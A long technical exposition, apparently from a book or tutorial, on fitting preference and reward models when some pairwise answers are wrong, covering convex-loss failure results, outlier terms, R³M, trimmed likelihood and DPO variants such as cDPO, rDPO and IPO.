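Both fits get the penalizers, half of the questions, wrong, and unlimited answers wouldn't change that. A hypothetical set of ten answers to the large-margin question, ten to the puller and twenty to the penalizer, with one in ten flipped, shows why. Under the hinge loss, each answer with a margin below 1 pulls the weights in the direction of its difference vector. The nine correct large-margin answers stop pulling once the weight of space reaches 1/40. Beyond that, the flipped large-margin answer pulls the weight down with a force of 40. The other questions pull it up with a force of at most 24, because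 each of their three sets of ten answers has nine pulling up and one pulling down, a net of eight.

The weight of space therefore stays at 0.025. The puller pushes the weight of quiet up with a force of 40, while the penalizers push it down with a force of 16, so it rises until the puller's margin reaches 1. At that point, quiet counts for nearly eight times as much as space.

Minimizing the number of contradicted answers would avoid the error, since the true weights contradict 10% of the answers and the hinge fit contradicts 50%. The true weights also minimize the ramp loss.

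The theorem assumes that the loss is convex, has no corners, and never rises as the margin grows but falls towards zero. The logistic loss meets these conditions. The hinge loss has a corner, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it fails on the flats anyway. The theorem also assumes a linear function and examples tailored to the loss and the flip rate. It proves that such failures exist but doesn't show that they are common.

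Long and Servedio also ran an experiment with 100 simulated data sets of 4,000 examples, each with 21 yes-or-no features. A majority vote of the features classified every example correctly until the researchers flipped 10% of the labels. After the flips, boosting had an average training error of 30% with the logistic loss and 33% with the exponential loss. These data sets followed the same design as the four examples, so they too are weak evidence about ordinary data.

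### Ways round the theorem

Van Rooyen and colleagues showed that a loss that is both convex and symmetric must be a straight line. If ℓ is convex, then K − ℓ(m) is concave, but symmetry makes it equal to ℓ(−m), which is convex, and only a straight line is both. Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply to the unhinged loss, 1 − m, because this loss keeps decreasing past zero as m grows. When the size of the weights is limited, minimising this loss gives weights in the direction of the sum of the difference vectors. On average, flipping each comparison with the same probability shortens that sum without changing its direction.

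They also prove that a support vector machine gives the same direction if the penalty on large weights is strong enough. This happened with the first four answers about flats at C = 0.1. In the new example, the sum over the four questions points towards (43, 3), which gets all four right. A low C can therefore protect against random flips even when there are many answers.

But a method can tolerate noise and still be wrong. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) describes error-free examples on which minimizing the unhinged loss gives wrong answers for half the data. In one version, a quarter of the vectors are (1, 0), a quarter are about (0.05, 1), and half are (0.05, −0.1). The weights (1, 0) match them all. Minimizing the unhinged loss instead gives weights that point along the average vector, about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the last group a margin of −0.006. This happens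 because increasing the margin on an answer the model already matches lowers the unhinged loss as much as the same increase on a mismatch.

Limiting the weights in boosting has the same problem. For any limit on the sum of their absolute values set in advance, Long and Servedio construct data on which boosting misclassifies nearly half of the examples. They leave open whether choosing the limit from the data would help, though they doubt it. Stopping the fitting early doesn't help in general either.

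Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the restriction to linear functions, not to the loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues had already shown that the usual convex losses tolerate uniform flips if the program can choose any function, although a richer family of functions needs more data. This defence of the loss is weaker for comparisons. In the example with options A to D, the four utilities could take any values, but logistic fitting still ranked B above A because each margin had to be a difference between two utilities.

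### Slack that never fades

The soft margin limits each answer's coefficient to C, which only partly protects against wrong answers. An answer with a margin of −80 has the same coefficient as one with a margin of 0.9, but each contributes C times its difference vector to the weights, and that vector is largest when the two options differ most. A mistake on an easy question can therefore distort the weights most. LINMAP and IncVNM also penalize slack in proportion to its size, so they have the same weakness.

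The logistic loss behaves similarly. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) examines a model after 100 rounds of boosting with this loss on a Long–Servedio problem. The mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers still have weights close to the maximum of 1, while each penalizer has a small weight.

A bounded loss limits the influence of answers with large negative margins. The gradient of the sigmoid loss is largest at a margin of 0, where its magnitude is 0.25, and the gradient of the ramp loss is zero below a margin of −1. However, neither loss distinguishes a mistake from a correct answer that the model doesn't yet fit. Under the sigmoid loss, 37 answers with a margin of −5 have less combined influence than a single answer with a margin of 0. If someone needs step-free access and the model starts with the wrong sign for stairs, the few answers that reveal the need may have almost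 no influence.

Bounded losses are also non-convex, apart from constant ones, which are useless. A program that improves the weights in small steps can get stuck where no small change helps, even though a better function exists, so the result can depend on the starting weights. Nishimori and colleagues also point out that symmetric losses can recover the order of the options but not the size of the differences in utility.

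In their experiments, the gains outweighed these drawbacks. They trained an image-recognition network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits. They used the Bradley–Terry model to generate answers in which the larger digit tended to win, then flipped some of those answers at random. The table gives the share of new pairs in which the network picked the larger digit.

| Added flips | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
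|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The unhinged loss is steady at first but starts low, as Long and Servedio's example suggests. The ramp and sigmoid losses do best throughout, even with no added flips, when the answers follow the model that the logistic loss assumes. So part of their advantage is probably that they overfit less.

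Their accuracy still falls by more than 20 points when 40% of answers are flipped, although under the theorem the best function is unchanged. The theorem applies to average losses over unlimited data, as does the version for more than two possible answers in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026). At a flip rate of 40%, the factor 1 − 2ε is 0.2, so the gap between a good and a bad function shrinks to a fifth of its size. Detecting a gap that small takes roughly 25 times as many answers.

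Nishimori and colleagues also trained a language model on 20,000 comparisons from the public UltraFeedback data set, then had another language model judge its replies against reference replies. With no added flips, the judge preferred the trained model's reply 63.3% of the time for the sigmoid loss and 60.3% for the logistic loss. With 40% of the comparisons flipped, those rates fell to 60.7% and 55.5%.

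### How many answers are enough

Long and Servedio's theorem applies to minimising convex losses, but other methods can still learn from the same answers. Ge and colleagues note that efficient algorithms exist for learning a linear rule under uniform flips. Their results concern linear utilities with k features and non-negative weights that sum to 1. They distinguish between predicting a person's preferences on new pairs and estimating the weights.

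| Source of the pairs | Noise | Goal | Answers needed for an error of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed distribution | None | Predictions | About k/r |
| Well-spread random pairs | Bradley–Terry | Predictions | Polynomial in k and 1/r |
| Any fixed distribution | None | Weights | No number is always enough |
| Random pairs that vary in every direction | Bradley–Terry | Weights | About k/r² |
| Chosen by the program | None | Weights | About k ln(√k/r) |
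| Chosen by the program | Bradley–Terry | Weights | Polynomial in k and 1/r |

"Well-spread" means, roughly, that the pairs don't bunch up in any direction, so only a small share can be near ties. This rules out the hard case in which someone deliberately asks only about near ties. A "polynomial" guarantee can still be weak, because the number of answers may grow as a high power of k or 1/r.

The weights can be impossible to learn even without noise. If the chosen flat is better on every feature in every comparison, any non-negative weights fit all the answers. Bradley–Terry noise makes the weights easier to recover. If someone picks the flat with one more unit of space 73% of the time, the weight of space must be about 1, whereas a person who always picks it reveals only that the weight is positive. The estimate in the fourth row depends on how often each flat is picked, so it requires the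 Bradley–Terry model to be right. Extra flips would make the differences look smaller than they are.

When the program chooses the questions, each noise-free answer can halve the range of possible weights. When answers are noisy, Ge and colleagues' algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. The number of repetitions is proportional to 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer on a pair whose margin is r/√(k − 1). For two features and an error of 0.1, p₀ is 0.525 under the standard Bradley–Terry model, and the formula gives thousands of repetitions per question. This is partly because all utilities lie between 0 and 1, so even the best option beats the worst only 73% of the time. Repetition also helps only if the answers are independent. Someone who remembers and repeats a wrong first answer, or misreads the question the same way each time, will produce a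 clear majority for the wrong option.

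## A separate correction term for each suspect answer, from 2011

The ramp and sigmoid losses limit the influence of badly contradicted answers, but they aren't convex. Another approach keeps the problem convex by giving each answer an extra unknown, called an outlier term, to absorb its error. A penalty keeps this term at zero unless the answer fits badly, so terms above zero also identify suspect answers. Mateos and Giannakis applied this idea to consumer choices in *Robust Conjoint Analysis by Controlling Outlier Sparsity* (2011).

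### An outlier term beside each slack

They start from a soft margin with squared slacks. The slack of answer i is ξᵢ = max(0, 1 − margin), and its outlier term is oᵢ. The program chooses the weights and the outlier terms together, minimising

Σ (ξᵢ − oᵢ)² + λₒ Σ |oᵢ| + λ_w |w|²,

where λₒ is the price per unit of outlier term and λ_w sets the penalty on large weights. Setting oᵢ equal to ξᵢ removes the answer's misfit from the first sum, but adds λₒξᵢ to the second.

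For given weights, each outlier term has a simple best value. The derivative of (ξ − o)² + λₒo with respect to o is −2(ξ − o) + λₒ, which is zero at o = ξ − λₒ/2. If the slack is below λₒ/2, this value would be negative, and the best choice is o = 0. Substituting the best o gives the cost of each answer:

- ξ² if ξ is at most λₒ/2,
- λₒξ − λₒ²/4 if ξ is larger.

Mateos and Giannakis call this the "Huberized" squared hinge loss, after the statistician Peter Huber, whose loss for ordinary regression is also squared for small errors and linear for large ones. The slope of the Huberized loss never exceeds λₒ, while the slope of the squared hinge loss, 2ξ, has no upper limit.

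The table applies the method, with λ_w = 0.1, to the four answers about flats (A4 is the mistake) and the new decision N.

| Fit | Weights (space, quiet) | Outlier terms above zero | Margin of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared slacks, no outlier terms | (0.91, 2.17) | – | −1.61 |
| λₒ = 1 | (0.85, 1.87) | A4: 0.33 | −1.18 |
| λₒ = 0.1 | (0.54, 0.65) | A1: 0.41, A2: 0.30, A4: 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Squared slacks, A4 deleted | (0.91, 0.91) | – | 0.91 |

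At λₒ = 1, the program correctly flags only A4 but still gets N wrong, because A4's loss has the maximum slope and still affects the weights. Mateos and Giannakis suggest deleting the flagged answers and fitting the weights again, which gets N right here. At λₒ = 0.1, the program gets N right without any deletion, but it also gives outlier terms to A1 and A2, which are correct.

The ordinary soft margin already gives much of this protection. For large slacks, the Huberised loss differs from λₒ times the hinge loss only by a constant. The outlier terms therefore mainly improve on squared slacks, and they also provide a list of suspect answers.

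That may explain why the gains in Mateos and Giannakis's simulations were small. They simulated 50 people choosing between products with ten yes-or-no attributes, and replaced one of each person's answers with a coin toss. Compared with a support vector machine, their method reduced the error in the estimated weights by about 3% when the other answers were noisy and by 1–2% when they weren't. They describe the two methods as practically equal in the less noisy condition.

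### Counting the outlier terms

The absolute-value penalty approximates a simpler one, which adds a fixed amount λ₀ for every non-zero outlier term. Because this amount doesn't depend on the term's size, a non-zero term should equal the whole slack, so that the answer no longer affects the fit. Each answer then adds the smaller of ξ² and λ₀ to the objective.

This is closely related to least trimmed squares, an established method in robust statistics that discards a set number of the worst-fitting observations and minimises the squared errors of the rest. Mateos and Giannakis prove the connection for data in which people rate products. If the best solution has k non-zero outlier terms, its weights also solve the least-trimmed-squares problem with k ratings discarded. With k fixed, the total penalty on the outlier terms is fixed, so the objective is minimised when those terms cancel the k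 largest errors. The same argument works for slacks.

Suppose we know that one of the four answers about flats is wrong, and require a margin of at least 1 from the other three. If we delete A4, the smallest weights that work are (1, 1), with a sum of squares of 2. Deleting A3 instead gives (1, 3), with a sum of 10, and deleting A1 or A2 gives (2, 5), with a sum of 29. The program penalizes large weights, so it deletes A4 and recovers the true weights exactly. The 2005 method, which deletes as few answers as possible, would have deleted none, because some weights fit all four.

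Counting is impractical for large data sets. There are only 120 ways to discard two answers out of 16, but more than 10¹³⁹ ways to discard 100 out of 1,000, and the general problem is NP-hard. The sum of absolute values is the closest convex approximation to the count, but it only reduces the influence of suspect answers and doesn't remove it.

Mateos and Giannakis also propose a compromise. After a first fit, the program changes the penalty weight on each outlier term o to λ₀/(|o| + a small constant) and fits again. Larger terms get smaller weights, so every non-zero term adds a penalty of about λ₀. A couple of rounds were enough to improve the estimates, but the problem is no longer convex, so the result depends on the starting point.

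### Setting the price of an outlier term

As λₒ falls, more answers receive outlier terms. In a companion paper on electricity readings, *Robust Nonparametric Regression via Sparsity Control with Application to Load Curve Data Cleansing* (2011), Mateos and Giannakis compute the solutions for a range of λₒ values. A researcher who knows how many readings are bad can pick a value that flags that many. One who knows the variance of the ordinary noise can pick the value at which the unflagged readings vary by about that much. Neither method is easy to apply to choices, because the number of mistakes is usually unknown and a choice has no measured error whose variance can be checked.

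They warn against plain cross-validation when there are several outliers, because a correct held-out reading can look wrong if the outliers have distorted the fit to the remaining data. But in Tibshirani's simulations in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (2013), errors in the held-out data largely didn't interfere with choosing the penalty on the correction terms. She also suggests considering only penalties that flag a plausible share of the data, such as 15% or less. The two views are compatible if the data set is large and its errors are random, but cross-validation is less safe for a short questionnaire, as the example of the four flats showed.

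### From logistic regression to reward models

Tibshirani added the same kind of correction to logistic regression, the usual way to fit a Bradley–Terry model. Her method amounts to giving each observation an extra feature that is 1 for that observation and 0 for all others. Montazery and Wilson's repair for inconsistent answers also uses such features, but it penalizes the squares of their weights, which spreads small corrections over many answers. An absolute-value penalty sets most corrections to exactly zero.

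She tested the correction on classification. With 500 simulated examples and 30% of one class mislabelled, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 84.2%. With no mislabelled examples, accuracy was about 96.6% with or without the correction. She also tried the method on 62 tissue samples from a colon cancer study, nine of which biologists suspected were mislabelled. It flagged seven samples, all among those nine.

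Researchers then brought outlier detection to comparisons collected online. *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* (2015) uses a linear model and notes that the Bradley–Terry model could replace it. R³M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, uses the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models. If m is the margin of an answer and δ its outlier term, the probability of the answer is

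σ(m + δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

For each answer, R³M minimises −ln σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|. A negative δ would only make the recorded answer less probable, so δ is zero or positive. For positive δ, the derivative is −(1 − σ(m + δ)) + λ. Setting this to zero gives σ(m + δ) = 1 − λ, and therefore

δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).

R³M flags an answer whenever the model gives the chosen option a probability below 1 − λ, and δ raises that probability to exactly 1 − λ. Training alternates between computing δ with this formula and taking an ordinary step to improve the reward model, so the corrections add almost no computation.

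Substituting the formula for δ leaves a loss that depends only on the margin:

- ln(1 + e^(−m)) if m is at least ln(1/λ − 1),
- λ(ln(1/λ − 1) − m) − ln(1 − λ) if m is smaller.

The lower part is a straight line with a slope of −λ, so the slope's magnitude never exceeds λ for any answer. For example, if λ = 0.2 and the model contradicts an answer by 3, the threshold is ln 4, or 1.39, and δ is 3 + 1.39 = 4.39. The loss is then 0.2 × 4.39 − ln 0.8 = 1.10, compared with 3.05 under the ordinary logistic loss, and the slope's magnitude is 0.20 instead of 0.95.

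The formula treats a correct answer that the model hasn't learned yet in the same way. When training starts and all margins are near zero, a penalty weight of 0.2 gives every answer an outlier term of about 1.39. Each answer then contributes a gradient of size 0.2 with respect to its margin, where the logistic loss would give 0.5. An answer stays flagged, with the same gradient, until its margin passes 1.39, so many flagged answers already match the model's predictions. Weights above 0.5 flag only answers that conflict with the model's predictions, but they also give those answers larger gradients.

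The resulting loss is convex, has no corners and falls towards zero, so Long and Servedio's theorem applies to it. When 10% of the answers in their construction with flats are flipped and λ = 0.2, the best weights are about (0.11, 0.43), and the model still gets the penalizers wrong. A flipped answer to the large-margin question has a δ of 5.8, but it still pulls the weight on space down with a force of 0.2 × 40 = 8, because the pull grows with the difference vector, as in the soft margin.

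### A recovery theorem that also covers the ordinary method

Bukharin and colleagues prove a limit on the error of R³M for a simplified case with K possible pairs of prompt and reply, each with its own reward. They assume that at most s of the n answers are corrupted, that each true outlier term has a size of at most C, and that the sum of the squared rewards has a fixed limit. With high probability, the estimates then satisfy

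average squared error of the margins + average squared error of δ ≤ (4/g²) × (4s/n + C₀K/n),

where C₀ is a constant and g depends on the limits on the rewards and outlier terms. Without corruption, the error of ordinary maximum likelihood is of the order K/n. Corruption therefore leaves the order of the bound unchanged as long as s is no larger than about K. If K is fixed, the bound shrinks to zero as the data grow, provided that the corrupted share s/n does too. A steady error rate of 10% doesn't meet this condition.

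The theorem sets λ = 1/n, which makes every estimated correction δᵢ zero. The objective it analyses averages the logistic losses over the n answers but does not divide the penalty, λ Σ |δᵢ|, by n. Raising one δ by a unit lowers the average loss by less than 1/n and adds exactly 1/n to the penalty, so any correction increases the objective. In the training formula, which applies λ to each answer's own loss, the same setting corresponds to λ = 1, at which the threshold is minus infinity.

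The bound is therefore a result about plain maximum likelihood, within the assumed limit on the rewards. It shows that this method can also tolerate a vanishing share of bounded corruption. It gives no evidence that R³M does better, or that R³M finds the corrupted answers. Setting every δ to zero satisfies the part of the bound about δ because few of the true values differ from zero. The version in the 2024 conference proceedings keeps the first version's theorem and setting of λ.

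The bound is also loose. If a margin and its outlier term can together reach 5, the factor 4/g² is about 90,000. With 1% of the answers corrupted, the first part of the bound alone exceeds 3,600, far above any squared error possible under those limits. In a collection of language-model replies, nearly every one is new, so K is larger than n. Bukharin and colleagues note that their result extends to rewards that are linear in a set of features, which would replace K with a smaller number.

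### Tests on robots and language models in 2024

The case for R³M therefore rests on experiments. Bukharin and colleagues first trained three simulated robots, called HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, with a reward model learned from simulated comparisons. They generated wrong answers in three ways:

- Under stochastic noise, the chance of choosing the better of two clips of movement is σ(difference in reward/τ), so errors fall mostly on close calls and become more common as τ rises.
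- Under myopic noise, the simulated person gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning.
- Under irrational noise, the person reverses the answers with the largest differences in reward, which are the easiest questions.

R³M earned higher returns than the ordinary logistic loss in almost every condition. The exception was HalfCheetah with irrational noise in 6.25% of the answers, where R³M reached 90% of the return available with the true reward and the ordinary loss reached 94%. When the noise affected 25% of the answers, both did badly: R³M reached 21% and the ordinary loss 9%.

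Some of the advantage probably has nothing to do with outliers. Stochastic noise is the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards divided by τ, and the ordinary loss can already learn from such answers. The researchers also chose each method's settings by the robots' returns, which someone with only noisy answers couldn't do, and R³M had an additional setting, λ, with nine values to try.

R³M-DPO applies R³M to language models by combining it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons of its outputs without a separate reward model. For each reply, DPO computes the log of the ratio between the reply's probability under the new model and its probability under the starting model. The margin is β times the difference between the preferred reply's log-ratio and the other reply's. R³M-DPO adds δ to this margin.

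They trained Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, on two public collections of human comparisons, one of dialogues and one of summaries of Reddit posts. For 800 prompts per task, Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, then compared the trained model's replies with the starting model's. A reply counted as a win only if Claude preferred it both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. The table gives the win rates from both versions of the paper. Those in the published version are averages of three runs, with a margin of uncertainty.

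| Method | Dialogue, first version | Dialogue, published | Summaries, first version | Summaries, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R³M-DPO | 64.1% | 63.5% ± 3.2 | 62.1% | 62.3% ± 0.2 |
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.2% ± 3.9 | 57.7% | 60.0% ± 1.0 |
| SLiC-HF, which uses a hinge loss | 62.3% | 62.6% ± 1.5 | 58.4% | 59.5% ± 0.5 |
| Filtering, then DPO | 55.1% | 53.3% ± 0.7 | 62.6% | 63.2% ± 0.7 |

R³M-DPO beats DPO on both tasks, though its lead on summaries shrank from 4.4 points to 2.3 between the versions, and the ranges for dialogue overlap. In dialogue, it is barely ahead of SLiC-HF, whose hinge loss also limits the influence of each answer, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the outlier terms specifically. When the researchers flipped another 10% or 20% of the answers at random, R³M-DPO stayed ahead of DPO.

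R³M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the summary data contain more errors, but the shares also depend on λ and the size of the fitted margins. With λ = 0.75, one of the values they tried on both tasks, the method flags any answer that the model gave a probability below 25%. The Bradley–Terry model predicts some such answers, and others will reflect differences in taste instead of errors.

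The researchers also asked Claude 3 about a sample of the comparisons, and it agreed with the human answers R³M had flagged less often than with the others. This supports R³M's choice of suspect answers. But Claude 3 also judged the final replies, so both results may partly reflect its own preferences.

### Dropping answers outright

The filtering method in the table trains one DPO model on all the comparisons, drops those whose margin under that model is below a threshold, and trains a second model on the rest. This doubles the compute needed for training. The method did slightly better than R³M-DPO on summaries but worse than plain DPO on dialogue, so filtering out low-margin comparisons can make the results worse.

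Tibshirani describes two ways such a filter can fail, both because the first model is also fitted to the mistakes. Mistaken answers can pull the model so close to themselves that they no longer look unusual, which is called masking, or so far from the correct answers that those look wrong, which is called swamping. The soft-margin fit to the flats at C = 17 is an example of masking, because it matches A4 so well that a filter would not remove it.

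A filter may also delete the few correct answers that reveal something missing from the model, such as a need for step-free access. *RIME*, a 2024 method for training robots from noisy preferences, filters repeatedly during training instead of once. It gives the reward model a warm start to counter the errors that build up when the filter selects wrongly.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, combine fitting and deletion in a single objective, the trimmed likelihood. If a share ε of the N answers may be corrupt, they look for the weights w and the set S of (1 − ε)N answers that together maximise

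Σ ln P(answer i | w), summed over the answers in S.

This is least trimmed squares with the Bradley–Terry likelihood in place of squared errors. A discarded answer has no influence, whereas in R³M it still has an influence of λ. To avoid searching every possible set of answers, the program alternates between keeping the answers that the current weights make most probable and finding the best weights for those answers. It stops when the likelihood barely improves.

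The result can depend on where the search starts. With ε at 25%, the program drops one of the four answers about flats. If we also limit the length of the weight vector, as Mandal and colleagues do, the best solution drops A4 and gets N right. But the search starts with all weights at zero, where every answer is equally probable, so the first deletion is arbitrary. If it deletes A4, the weights fitted to the other three answers make A4 the least probable, and the search stops there. If it deletes A3, the next weights make A3 the least probable, and the search stops with a model that gets N wrong.

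Mandal and colleagues prove that such stopping points are accurate under stricter conditions. The corrupted share must be small, there must be many comparisons, and their difference vectors must vary enough in every direction. The error in the weights then shrinks almost in proportion to ε, although the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the feature vectors. The guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses which answers to corrupt, and the adversary may also alter the options' features. To handle altered features, the program removes suspicious difference vectors before it fits the weights.

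Unlike the theorem for R³M, this one covers a method that discards answers, and it allows a fixed share of corrupted answers instead of one that shrinks toward zero. But the researcher has to supply ε. Some mistakes remain if the value is too low, while a value that is too high makes the program delete correct answers, starting with those to which the current model assigns the lowest probability. Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in a simulated grid world and left language models to later work.

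## Assuming one error rate for all answers in language-model training, from 2017

Deleting or correcting individual answers requires guessing which ones are wrong. A researcher can instead assume that every answer has the same chance of being wrong and build that chance into the loss. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) when they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. Language-model developers later adopted their general approach.

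### A tenth of the answers at random

Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip they preferred in each pair. A neural network learned a reward function from their answers, while the robot or game player learned to earn that reward. The contractors made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

They fitted the rewards with a modified Bradley–Terry model that assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the chance of choosing the option whose margin is m becomes

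P = 0.9σ(m) + 0.05.

Christiano and colleagues argue that people have a constant chance of making an error, however large the difference in reward. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model handles such errors badly.

The loss, −ln P, cannot exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, whereas the ordinary logistic loss has no upper limit. An answer's loss falls as its margin m rises, at a rate of 0.9σ(m)(1 − σ(m))/P. This rate is 0.45 at a margin of 0, peaks at 0.63 near −1.5, and then drops to 0.11 at −5 and 0.0008 at −10.

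Like the ramp and sigmoid losses, this loss is bounded and therefore not convex. But it keeps the Bradley–Terry scale, so the true utilities minimise the average loss if the assumed error rate is right. In the earlier example with options A to D, a flip rate of 10% made logistic fitting rank B above A. Fitting 0.8σ(m) + 0.1 to the same answers recovers their true utilities, 7 for A and 6 for B.

The cap doesn't help with the four answers about flats, because an allowance for error only matters when the model can't fit the error, and here it can. Large weights that match all four answers, including the mistake, bring the total loss down to 0.21, while large weights in the true direction leave it at 3.15.

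Christiano and colleagues report that their changes to the basic method helped in early experiments. However, none of their published tests removes the 10% assumption, and the simulated answers in those tests contained no mistakes for it to correct. A later benchmark, *B-Pref* (2021), included simulated teachers that reversed each answer with a constant probability, so researchers could test their methods against such errors.

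### Why DPO pushes margins up without limit

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from an older method that trains a separate reward model. That method then maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. For a given reward r, the best model gives reply y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

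where π₀ is the starting model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin:

m = β [ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))].

DPO minimises the logistic loss of this margin, −ln σ(m). Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that the method made this kind of training accessible to many more researchers, although they did not find data and settings that worked until about autumn 2023.

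Preference datasets usually contain one answer per pair of replies, so one reply wins the only recorded comparison. The pull of that answer is σ(−m), which is positive at every margin, so training keeps raising the margin unless something else stops it, even when the answer is mistaken. With β at 0.1, a margin of 3 means that the odds of the chosen reply against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

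Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that β no longer keeps the model near its starting point when one of two replies always wins. The best model under DPO then never produces the other reply, whatever β is. In small samples, a reply can win every comparison by chance. If people prefer a reply 80% of the time, there is a 51% probability that three independent answers all favour it.

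In a small simulation, Azar and colleagues compared each pair of three possible replies once, with consistent answers. DPO learned to always produce the winner at every value of β they tried. Azar and colleagues suggest that this is less of a problem in practice for separate reward models, because researchers regularise them and the models underfit the data. Christiano and colleagues, for example, adjusted the penalty on weights to keep the loss on held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

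### Label smoothing puts a ceiling on the margin

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse two ways to include a flip rate ε in DPO. The probability of a recorded answer is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), which is the 2017 formula when ε is 5%. Write ℓ(m) for the logistic loss, −ln σ(m). Because the logarithm is concave, the negative log of this probability is never larger than

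(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m).

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed minimising this upper bound in a 2023 note and called the method conservative DPO (cDPO). It is a form of label smoothing, an established technique that treats each training label as, say, 90% certain instead of fully certain.

Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the cDPO loss simplifies to ℓ(m) + εm. It is the DPO loss plus a small charge on the margin itself. The pull is σ(−m) − ε, which reaches zero at

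m = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

At ε = 0.1 this target is ln 9, or about 2.2. Training lowers any margin above the target, so a single answer can't drive the model to an extreme. But the pull of a badly contradicted answer no longer fades as it did in 2017, and is still 0.89 at a margin of −5.

cDPO doesn't undo the effect of the flips. Flips already shrink the margins under logistic fitting, and cDPO shrinks them further. With many answers to each question, a flip rate of 10% and ε set correctly, true margins of 1, 3 and 7 become 0.61, 1.32 and 1.51. cDPO therefore works only as regularisation.

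### A correction that is right on average

The other method, robust DPO or rDPO, adapts a correction that Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013 for classification with noisy labels. Its loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the correct answer has a margin of m. With probability 1 − ε the recorded answer is correct and has the loss above. With probability ε it is reversed, so m and −m change places. In the average of the two cases, the terms in ℓ(−m) cancel, and the terms in ℓ(m) add up to

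[(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(m) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m).

The average loss on the noisy answers therefore equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct ones. In the example built from Long and Servedio's construction, flipping 10% of the answers caused errors with the logistic and hinge losses, but rDPO would get every question right given the right ε and enough answers.

The rDPO loss also simplifies, to ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε). The added term is a multiple of the unhinged loss, and it rewards a larger margin where cDPO penalizes one. The upward pull on the margin is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), so at ε = 0.1 it never falls below 0.125. If the data contain only one answer for a pair, rDPO pushes the margin up without limit, and more strongly than DPO does. At a flip rate of 10%, the margin can stay finite only if at least one in ten answers for the pair disagrees with the rest.

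Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO also pushes harder in the wrong direction when an answer is wrong, but they argue that correct answers outnumber wrong ones. At a margin of 0, each answer has a pull of 0.625, so nine correct answers for every wrong one give an average of 0.9 × 0.625 − 0.1 × 0.625 = 0.5. DPO has the same average pull when every answer is correct, but with this mixture it averages 0.4, and cDPO averages 0.32.

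A language model rarely sees the same pair of replies twice, so this averaging has to happen across similar pairs. If the model is large enough to fit each answer separately, correct answers on similar pairs can't offset a mistaken one, and rDPO only makes the model fit the mistake faster.

### A fixed target for every answer

Azar and colleagues tackle the unlimited margin without assuming a flip rate. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the chance that people prefer the model's reply to one from a fixed source, again with a charge for moving away from the starting model. With the margin defined as in DPO, this amounts to minimising

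(m − ½)²

for each answer. In the case where one of two replies always wins, and the starting model produces both equally often, IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)). This is 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 0.1, so β works as intended.

IPO also tolerates uniform flips, in the sense that they don't change the order of its margins. If people choose the better reply with probability p, the best-fitting margin is p − ½, and flips multiply it by 1 − 2ε.

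The drawback is that IPO treats easy and close choices almost alike. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that the single target exaggerates small differences and suppresses large ones. In the example with options A to D, IPO sets D to 0, C to 0.45, B to 0.91 and A to 0.50, which ranks B above A even without extra flips. Azar and colleagues' derivation avoids this problem by assuming that both replies in each pair are drawn independently from the same source. In that case, IPO scores each reply by how often it beats a random one.

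The table compares the pulls at ε = 0.1. A negative value means the answer pulls its own margin down. The IPO figures depend on how its loss is scaled, so only their signs and relative sizes matter.

| Loss | Margin −5 | Margin 0 | Margin 2.2 | Margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| Constant error, as in 2017 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| cDPO | 0.89 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.09 |
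| rDPO | 1.12 | 0.625 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
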